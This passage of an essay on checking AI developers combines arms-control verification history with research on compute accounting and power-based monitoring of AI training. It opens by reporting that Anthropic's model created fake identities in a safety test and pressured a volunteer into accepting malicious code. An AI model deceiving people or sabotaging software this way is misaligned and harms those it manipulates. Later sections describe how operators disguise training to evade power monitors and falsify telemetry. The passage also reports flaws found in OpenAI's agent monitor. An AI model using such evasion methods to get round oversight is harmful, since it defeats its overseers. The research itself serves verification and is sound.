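Tests can themselves be dangerous. According to Anthropic, its Claude Mythos 5 model created fake identities during a UK AI Security Institute test and used them to pressure a real volunteer to accept malicious code into a software project. The institute told reporters that its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. Containment therefore has to prevent the model from harming outsiders, in addition to preventing its theft.

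The charge of capture is harder to answer. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that free tokens are worth money, and that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme backed by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

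METR has nonetheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from automated research. METR objected, for example, to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that the report relied on. Anthropic later gave METR more access, which is some evidence that criticism does not lead straight to expulsion. But METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access, and outsiders cannot know whether concern about access has ever softened a report.

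The Gujarat experiment suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on anyone's integrity. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and a public body could assign evaluators and have others repeat part of their work. Random assignment would be difficult because so few organisations are qualified and an evaluator needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when learning a client's business is expensive, so an evaluator might spend two or three years at one developer before moving to another.

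Outside evaluators are short of people. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands. Large auditing and consulting firms could supply more people, and Anthropic already uses Accenture as well as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. But Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The re-checkers in the Gujarat trial came from engineering colleges that never audited the same plants, and universities could do similar work for AI.

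A small team can still find specific faults. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this. METR staff have argued in the past that they are limited more by how much information developers will share than by how few staff they have. Evaluators also depend on candid interviews, which may be harder to get now that OpenAI has dismissed a researcher over his communications with METR.

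## What made inspection possible between hostile states

A company whose evaluator leaks its secrets may lose money and part of its lead. An inspector from a hostile state can do more damage, because someone who counts missiles also learns where they are and how well they are guarded. Rival governments have still let each other's inspectors into missile bases and chemical plants, though they have refused far more often. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers the most developed explanation of when they agree.

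### How much access is enough, and how much is too much

In their model, one state could secretly build weapons and a rival wants to prevent it. A deal would let both avoid an arms race or a war. The rival must be likely enough to detect cheating to deter it, which sets a minimum level of access. But inspectors also learn things unrelated to the deal. If they learn enough, their government may do better by attacking, or by building weapons designed to exploit what it now knows, than by keeping the deal. The first state will foresee this danger and refuse any access beyond that point, which sets a maximum. A deal that depends on inspectors is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

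A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two limits work. Let d be the chance that inspectors detect cheating, which rises with their access. A state that cheats gains 60 if it escapes detection and loses 40 if caught, so it has no expected gain from cheating once d reaches 60 per cent. The deal is worth 40 to the inspecting state. Exploiting what its inspectors have learned would be worth 50 × d, which exceeds 40 once d passes 80 per cent. Any level of access that puts d between 60 and 80 per cent therefore satisfies both limits.

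| Invented case | Minimum d | Maximum d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 80% | Deal with inspectors |
| Other military secrets at the same sites: exploiting them is worth 80 × d | 60% | 50% | No deal |
| Successful cheating gains 240 instead of 60 | 86% | 80% | No deal |
| Successful cheating gains 240, but inspectors learn nothing else of use | 86% | 100% | Deal with inspectors |
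| Other secrets at the same sites, but satellites alone detect 60% of cheating | 60% | No inspectors needed | Deal without inspectors |

The fourth row illustrates the model's most surprising result, that the two states can always reach a deal if inspection reveals nothing beyond compliance, however tempting it is to cheat. They can raise access until cheating has no chance of success. Distrust alone therefore does not explain why arms control is rare. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

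Naval treaties between the world wars fit the last row. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, and newspapers and spies could follow its progress, so the treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspectors. The same governments never agreed on limits for armies and air forces, which they could have checked only by sending inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks of war material had run so low. France was relying on a British promise of protection against Germany, and inspectors would have revealed how poorly equipped Britain was to keep it.

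Iraq after 1991 fits the second row. It had ended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had hidden the weapons and also guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used the teams' visits to contact people plotting a coup. Washington took Iraq's refusals as a sign of guilt. That inference would be correct under the theory of unravelling described earlier, but a state may also refuse inspection because openness is dangerous to it.

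Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. That is doubtful. Inspectors returned in November 2002 with much better access, including to the palaces, and found no active programme, but the United States invaded four months later.

### Which technologies are easiest to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) connects the two limits to two features of the technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors have to look harder, which raises the minimum. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. If its use is widespread, an inspector sent to check one weapon will see many others, which lowers the maximum. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases.

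| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to a deal | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles. Deals rely on intelligence or tightly limited inspection |
| **They look alike** | Production of nuclear fuel, chemical weapons. Deals need intrusive inspection, which states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970, biotechnology since 1953. Almost no deals |

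Satellites moved from the top left of this table to the bottom right as they developed. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Only close inspection could have settled whether such spacecraft were weapons, but by then armed forces depended on satellites for so much that the Reagan administration considered the necessary disclosures an unacceptable risk.

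In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, but in 1972 they agreed to limit missile launchers without using inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the change. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American satellites could already find the main Soviet launch sites in 1962, but that military and space rockets then used the same boosters and pads. By the early 1970s military missiles were in underground silos and space rockets were not, so satellite photographs could distinguish them. The two explanations are compatible, and the second means that a government can make its own promises easier to check by keeping its military and civilian equipment separate.

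The classification depends on judgement, and only five cases fall in the bottom right-hand group. One of them, biotechnology, is covered by a treaty, but Vaynman and Volpe still count it as support for their theory because the treaty has no means of verification. A theory that counts both a missing treaty and a weak one as support is hard to refute. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to join this group.

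### Three inspections or seven

The talks on a complete nuclear test ban, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in 1958, show this trade-off. Monitoring stations could detect large tests from far away but could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send teams to inspect the sites of a sample of unexplained tremors on Soviet territory.

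*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that in the early 1960s the United States usually sought 20 inspections a year, enough to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors. The United States later came down to between eight and ten, and then to seven, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three, then none, then two or three. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report from April 1963, describes a Western offer of about 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year.

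A misunderstanding made it harder for the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on a number of inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes two conversations in late 1962 between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister, with no interpreter present. Dean maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten inspections, but the Soviet side understood two to four. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting the lower figure, then learned that the United States had not offered it. In July 1963 he withdrew his offer and refused all inspection. Within two weeks the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect explosions without inspectors. They left underground tests out of the ban.

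Khrushchev called the inspectors spies. In a memoir, he wrote that if Moscow had let them in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, so he had a bluff to protect. His suspicion also had some basis, since President Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. However, a memoir written years later is weak evidence of motive, and the American military had its own reasons to oppose a complete test ban. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could stay ahead in nuclear weapons only through energetic testing in all environments. Even if the two sides had agreed on how many inspections to allow, the Senate might not have approved the treaty.

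### Who decides that verification is adequate

In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), the political scientist Nancy Gallagher examined why governments so rarely agreed on what would count as adequate verification of nuclear treaties. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) summarises her point that instruments have measurable limits, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. For example, a state can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would hide the test depends on the rock, the engineering and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulties.

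American officials had the same argument among themselves in 1965. A formerly secret history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) records the agency's view that three inspections a year would detect as much as seven would have in 1963, because detection had improved. Seven inspections cover a third of 21 unexplained tremors, and if better instruments leave only nine unexplained, three inspections also cover a third. By that reasoning, the United States could have accepted Khrushchev's earlier offer without losing anything.

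American officials were discussing the same detection equipment but disagreed about how much an undetected test would matter. The agency thought that any test small enough to escape detection would probably not affect the military balance. The Joint Chiefs thought secret tests could shift the balance in Moscow's favour, and that a few inspections would make little difference because nobody would request one for a test that had gone unnoticed. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, mostly agreed with the agency. Moscow was no longer offering any inspections, and when Washington proposed technical talks that spring, the Soviet representative replied that the obstacles were political, not scientific.

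Joint technical work can at least narrow the dispute. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met and agreed on a network of 170 control posts, which they expected to detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The agreement soon broke down when new American data seemed to show, wrongly, that they had badly underestimated the problem of earthquakes. A much longer effort began in 1976, when a Group of Scientific Experts, with seismologists from East, West and neutral countries, started meeting in Geneva to design a shared monitoring system. They ran three large international trials, in which they exchanged real data and found out what went wrong. By the time governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, the group had already tested much of the treaty's monitoring system.

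The resulting network has some 300 sensor stations around the world and detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. But the treaty has never come into force, because the United States, China and several other countries whose approval it needs have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly on the ground that nobody could verify it well enough. Two decades of shared experiments had given governments a reliable way to detect tests, but had not settled how much uncertainty they should accept. Daley adds that the group worked within an existing arms-control system, which makes it an imperfect model for a new field.

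### Inspectors at missile plants and bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles travelled on trucks and could move at night, so satellites could not reliably count them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories and concluded that they could not accept their own proposal.

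The negotiators solved the problem by limiting what inspectors could see. Each side could station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, also made a permitted long-range missile, one stage of which closely resembled part of a banned one. Inspectors therefore used a scanner at the gate that could tell the two apart without revealing details of the permitted missile. They watched crews destroy the banned missiles, but the owner could first remove the warhead and guidance system. Each side could also make 20 short-notice visits a year to listed sites for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, up to 185 in total. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by the 1991 deadline.

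Better procedures only partly explain the agreement. The Soviet political leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev had also concluded that the armed forces were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman count this as a new assessment of the risk, which fits their theory. But Gorbachev also badly wanted a treaty, which may have made the risks of inspection easier for him to accept. If so, his willingness to make a deal came first and influenced how severe the trade-off seemed.

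Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. Vaynman and Volpe regard the time limit as a way to contain the damage from disclosure. But it also left the two countries with no agreed way to examine a missile, which became a problem when the United States accused Russia of testing and then deploying a banned cruise missile. American intelligence had noticed the missile, but Russia denied the accusation. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's container, which did not satisfy the United States. The United States left the treaty that August.

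New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Each country could make 18 inspections a year, and they used nearly all of them until the pandemic halted inspections in 2020. By then, the two had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

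Inspectors could choose a missile at random and count its warheads, as the Arms Control Association reported when inspections began. The host could cover the warheads, so inspectors learned how many there were but not how they were built. The inspectors could not count the warheads in storage or the short-range nuclear weapons that the treaty did not limit.

Inspections never resumed after the pandemic. Russia blocked them in August 2022, complaining that sanctions prevented its own inspectors from travelling, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. President Putin said the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. This is the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, although the argument was also convenient for a government that wanted to pressure Washington. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

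Those last three years give a rough idea of what inspectors had added. American intelligence could still watch silos, submarines and bombers, and it found no large-scale activity above the limits, but it could not count the warheads inside a missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an official assessment that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" in 2024. The U.S. State Department (2025) said it could not certify that Russia was complying.

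### Chemical plants and germ laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers an industry full of trade secrets. Its inspectors regularly visit declared weapons sites and chemical plants. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site elsewhere, and the accused country may not refuse. However, under a procedure called managed access, the country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also restrict chemical analysis to checking for listed substances, and limit inspectors to some of the buildings, which they choose at random. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

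Vaynman and Volpe explain that governments could accept such visits because few military units handled chemical weapons, so inspectors would learn little about the rest of the armed forces. The main resistance came from companies, which pressed for limits to protect their processes. Managed access met many of their concerns.

By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared. They had less success with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, kept part of its programme secret and used chemical weapons again. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how managed access would work against a government determined to hide something.

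The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and Russia did not admit responsibility for the outbreak until 1992.

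Biology is harder to inspect than chemistry, so inspectors might not have prevented this. A programme can grow what it needs from a small sample, so it does not have to keep a large stockpile. The same fermenter can make vaccines or weapons, and covering equipment to protect trade secrets could also hide evidence of weapons work. American and British experts who visited four Soviet sites in January 1991 left convinced that the programme was offensive, but they already had Pasechnik's information, and their hosts continued to deny that it was. Governments negotiated over an inspection system for biology from 1995 until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, research on defence against germ weapons, and export controls.

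### Why signed treaties are a biased sample

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear verification system of each kind had no known major failure, while some weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. Before 1991, for example, international inspectors checked the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared and missed the secret ones. Baker also found that each of the strongest systems had grown out of a weaker one. The superpowers accepted inspectors for medium-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones, which mattered more to both.

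This record is encouraging, but it counts only the failures that someone later discovered and covers only the treaties that governments chose to sign. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. A high rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence of what would happen under a more demanding agreement. The United States, for example, could accept a ban on biological weapons without inspection partly because it had already given them up in 1969.

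New START may be another example. Russia appears to have stayed close to the limits for nearly three years after it suspended the treaty, with no inspectors on its bases. Either the limits suited its plans, or it expected the United States to notice a large build-up and match it. Either way, inspections were not the main reason it stayed close to the limits, though they may have kept the United States from assuming the worst.

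A state that detects a violation may also choose not to punish it. The 1963 treaty forbids underground tests that spread radioactive dust across borders, but this sometimes happened. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" under which the superpowers did not publicly criticize each other over such possible breaches. Each wanted to keep the treaty more than it wanted to expose the other. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will punish any cheating it detects, so their model would overstate the value of access whenever governments prefer to ignore cheating.

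The failed negotiations are useful evidence because they include states that did not sign. Declassified papers from the test-ban and satellite talks show officials worrying about what inspectors would reveal, which is evidence that the trade-off was a real obstacle. But the papers also show that some officials wanted to keep testing, and fear of spies was a respectable reason to give for refusing a treaty they disliked. Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but there are only a few, and historians cannot test whether the two sides in any of them would have signed without the trade-off.

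## How rival states could check each other's AI development

The United States and China have no agreement that lets either inspect the other's AI data centres. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance in 2025 whether America might pause AI development if the dangers grew too great, he said he did not know, partly because China might continue. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this the assurance dilemma, in which a state may want a deal but cannot know whether its rival will keep it.

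### When a leader would agree to be watched

Daley considers an agreement less demanding than a pause. Each state would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and a joint technical body would check records of chip use. Both states could keep developing AI, but neither would be caught by surprise. Daley thinks this arrangement is plausible if both sides expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become permanent, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy.

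An example with invented numbers shows why the leader is hard to persuade. Suppose a state gains 30 if it pulls ahead in secret and loses 40 if its rival does. If the state puts its chance of being the one ahead at p, it expects secrecy to bring a gain of 30p and a loss of 40(1 − p), so it prefers mutual warning when p is below 57 per cent. If the lead would be permanent, with the winner gaining 100 and the loser losing 100, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. Any state that thinks itself the likelier winner would then refuse mutual warning, even with better monitoring instruments.

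### Fear of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) gives another reason for openness. It argues that a state about to build AI far more capable than people would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would try to stop it by hacking its data centres or, if that failed, bombing them. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival that cannot tell a dangerous project from a data centre running chatbots might attack the wrong one, so the owner of a harmless data centre gains by letting inspectors see what it is for. The threat of sabotage in effect raises P, the expected penalty for hiding.

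Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot see each other's progress clearly enough, so they might miss a real breakthrough or attack over a false alarm. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney made a broader case against relying on this threat in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025).

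Even a credible threat gives a state a reason to be open only if the state has nothing to hide. If a project really was close to the line, the attacker could learn from an inspection when to strike. Inspections of a harmless site also carry a risk, because inspectors who learn what it does may learn how to disable it. A government that fears sabotage could reasonably decide to bury and scatter its data centres, much as Saddam Hussein kept inspectors away from the office that guarded him. The argument is therefore strongest for checks that reveal a site's purpose and very little else.

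### Counting compute

Most proposals would have states check each other's large training runs. Such a run needs thousands of chips, a great deal of power and months of coordination, so it leaves evidence before the model is finished. Its size is only a proxy for the danger that governments care about. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training compute because AI safety is too poorly understood to support a more direct rule. A common threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, which triggered a short-lived federal reporting duty in the United States and now triggers California's SB 53.

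The method of checking, called compute accounting, rests on a simple formula:

**compute = peak speed of a chip × share of that speed in use × time × number of chips**

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total usage to the US government twice a year, with billing and usage records as evidence.

If a chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work at 40 per cent of that speed, it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a day. A training run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29 days on 100,000 chips or 290 days on 10,000.

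Inspectors can compare that figure with several kinds of evidence. For example, a site might declare 100,000 chips and no large training run over 60 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the power draw of 1,000 leading chips at about 1 megawatt, so each chip uses roughly 24 kilowatt-hours a day.

| Evidence | Invented reading | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | 100,000 chips for 60 days | 6.0 million available |
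| Power meter | 144 gigawatt-hours | 6.0 million in use |
| Work logs that inspectors confirmed | Answering customers' requests, small experiments | 4.5 million |
| Left unexplained | | 1.5 million, or 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The unexplained chip-days are too few for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors could confirm only 3 million chip-days, the unexplained remainder would be just large enough for one.

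The power reading is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the energy a chip uses per operation depends on how it does the arithmetic, which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the effect on an older NVIDIA chip, the A100. In the worst case, a power meter alone could not exclude hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity for the declared kind of arithmetic. (The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster kind.) A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41 per cent. The most an operator could hide fell to 5.9 per cent when inspectors could also rerun the declared work under known conditions and the operator faced other restrictions.

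If these shares applied to the invented site's 100,000 chips and every hidden operation were useful, hidden work at 41 per cent of peak capacity would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 28 days. At 5.9 per cent, it would take 196 days. Power metering is therefore much more effective alongside confirmed work logs than by itself.

Inspectors also need to know that there are no other sites. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to examine one by one. But a site with 1,000 chips draws no more power than a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse, so its power use would not reveal it. One such site would need almost eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A hundred of them could complete it in a month if their operators could link them efficiently.

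Better algorithms slowly make any fixed threshold less effective. If new methods halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, after two years a developer could match today's run of 10²⁶ operations with 2.5 × 10²⁵, which would fit easily into the unexplained part of the table. Developers can also improve a model's results without a new training run by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Lowering the threshold would help for a while but would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers checking the research itself, by reviewing training runs for new methods and scanning users' prompts and models' outputs for forbidden work. Those checks would reveal far more than a count of operations, and a state could still run its experiments on a small secret cluster. Daley would treat training compute as a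 warning sign that governments will have to revise.

### Six layers of checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four claims that inspectors must confirm: the declared models and outputs came from the declared work, they have the properties the rules require, known data centres did nothing else, and there are no hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will target whichever claim is easiest to fake. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations at known sites but only 30 per cent of hidden sites, that state would use a hidden site and face only a 30 per cent chance of being caught.

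The paper then describes six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four claims.

| Layer | What inspectors observe | What can leak | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of the code and data a chip used | Models, code and customers' data, if the feature has a flaw or a back door | Some features are common, but none is proven against a hostile state |
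| Network taps | Data moving between chips or in and out of a site | The same data, unless the tap releases only fingerprints of it | Designs and early pilots |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals | How busy a site is and roughly what kind of work it does | Tests on single chips, and simulations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Anything the informant knows | Could start soon |
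| Interviews | Answers, and contradictions between them | Stray facts about projects and people | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Satellite images, intercepted messages, agents' reports | No agreed limit | Agencies exist, but cannot easily show others their evidence |

Features built into chips could give the most precise information because they are closest to the computation, but they also require the most trust. American inspectors would have to rely on data from Chinese chips, and Chinese inspectors on data from American ones, even though the designer or factory could have altered the chips. The remaining layers avoid this problem by monitoring the chip from outside or by asking the people who run it.

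The last three layers need no new technology. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person had a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing it, the figure used earlier for a developer's staff, a secret training run known to 200 people would have a 63 per cent chance of coming out. But a government would try to lower that chance by picking trusted staff, watching them and threatening to punish anyone who talked. The Soviet germ-weapons programme employed a very large staff and ran for years before a senior scientist defected.

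Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to deal with every obstacle they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and external layers of verification until engineers have built working versions and tested them by attacking them. They also warn that verification can concentrate power, because a device that can stop forbidden work can also stop other work. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a device to stop work.

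### Tests of power monitoring

As late as April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no published false-alarm rates for detecting AI training from power use. Researchers have since produced several.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from the power, temperature and activity readings that NVIDIA chips already produce. Their classifier was about 98 per cent accurate overall but caught only 43 per cent of training when it was disguised in the way that was hardest to detect. More seriously, the readings pass through software the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could falsify them.

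A probe outside a chip can help show whether the chip is being used to train AI. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on examples of only the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of cases for three disguises and 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth, which an additional rule raised to at least 98 per cent. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. A 69 per cent cut would extend a 29-day run to about 94 days.

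A classifier of this kind needs examples of cheating. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that needs only examples of permitted work and flags anything else. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to watch only a sample of chips or find a monitor with far fewer false alarms. The rate is also uncertain, because the chip was active for only half an hour of those 8.8 hours.

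The reliability of Kimpson's monitor depends on the recording of permitted work that it learns from. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, they soon notice, because the monitor sounds an alarm whenever that work runs. But if the operator slips training into the recording, the monitor may miss hidden training. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recording, spread it over several sessions and later test the monitor with work they know to be forbidden. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may have an innocent explanation.

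Governments are more likely to accept a meter where power enters a building than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). During a large training run, power use rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. When the operator did not try to hide this pattern, five minutes of readings revealed at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise hid training from up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still revealed at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. The method still needs a trial at a real site, because the power readings were simulated and other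 equipment with a similar rhythm can set off the detector.

### Fingerprints and proofs

Power readings cannot show which model a site was running or what it was for, but a network tap could supply evidence about that. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of the data passing through it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data and that nobody can feasibly use to reconstruct it. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. When inspectors pick a hash at random, the operator must put the matching data into a sealed facility, which reruns the work and checks that the result agrees.

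If a fraction p of the operator's records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If one record in a thousand is false, inspectors who check 3,200 records at random have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. The hypothetical site has 36.5 million chip-days a year. If each record covered the same amount of work, the false ones would account for 36,500 chip-days, far too few for a large training run. Sampling should therefore be precise enough to detect false records that hide a large run, provided the records are complete.

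Each side can check the tap without trusting the other's electronics. The cable that carries hashes to the inspectors passes through a passive splitter, which sends the operator a copy of the light signal, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. The tap stops a site from sending the results of hidden work out by cable, but it does not stop the work itself. Guards would still have to make sure that nobody carried the results out on a disk.

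Building a sealed facility that both sides trust is harder. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, suggests using three small groups of computers, with each side trusting one and a third party trusting the other. All three groups would run the same check on the same data, and an answer could leave the room only if their results matched. Researchers have built devices for checking nuclear warheads on a similar principle. These measure a warhead's radiation and show inspectors only whether it passed.

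A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical procedure that lets an operator show that a particular calculation gave a particular result without revealing the private data used, could replace the facility. Such proofs are slow. According to Cankaya's draft, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over about 2,000 tokens. But inspectors need only a sample, and 3,200 proofs of that size would take one chip about 30 days, or 30 chips about a day. Speed may therefore be a smaller obstacle than precision. AI chips round their numbers in an order that depends on how they divide the work, and nobody has yet reproduced that rounding efficiently inside a proof.

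Engineers have begun to build tools for such checks. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two pilots. In one, Amodo is fitting network taps to a rack of H200 chips and rerunning samples of the chips' work. In the other, the start-up Lucid Computing is operating racks of older H100s for a government-funded team that tries to defeat the monitoring and is allowed to publish its failures as well as its successes. Neither pilot appears to have produced public results yet.

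### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on what the two countries could check. The paper discusses three complementary approaches. Broadly, the oversight approach relies on people who have a right to look and ask questions, the proof approach on mathematics, and the infrastructure approach on equipment in or around the data centre.

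Oversight is the most familiar approach and could begin soonest. People can also judge matters that no sensor measures, such as whether a developer takes its own safety tests seriously. But visitors see more than they came to check, so oversight probably leaks the most information. Proof leaks the least and does not depend on anyone's honesty about the calculation it covers. However, it covers only declared work, so a proof about one model does not show that other chips at the site were idle. Infrastructure can address that gap by monitoring everything a site does, though it needs physical installation, guards and years of testing against attack. A workable scheme would probably use equipment to show that the records are complete, proofs or sealed facilities to check what is in them, and people to make sure nobody has tampered with the equipment.

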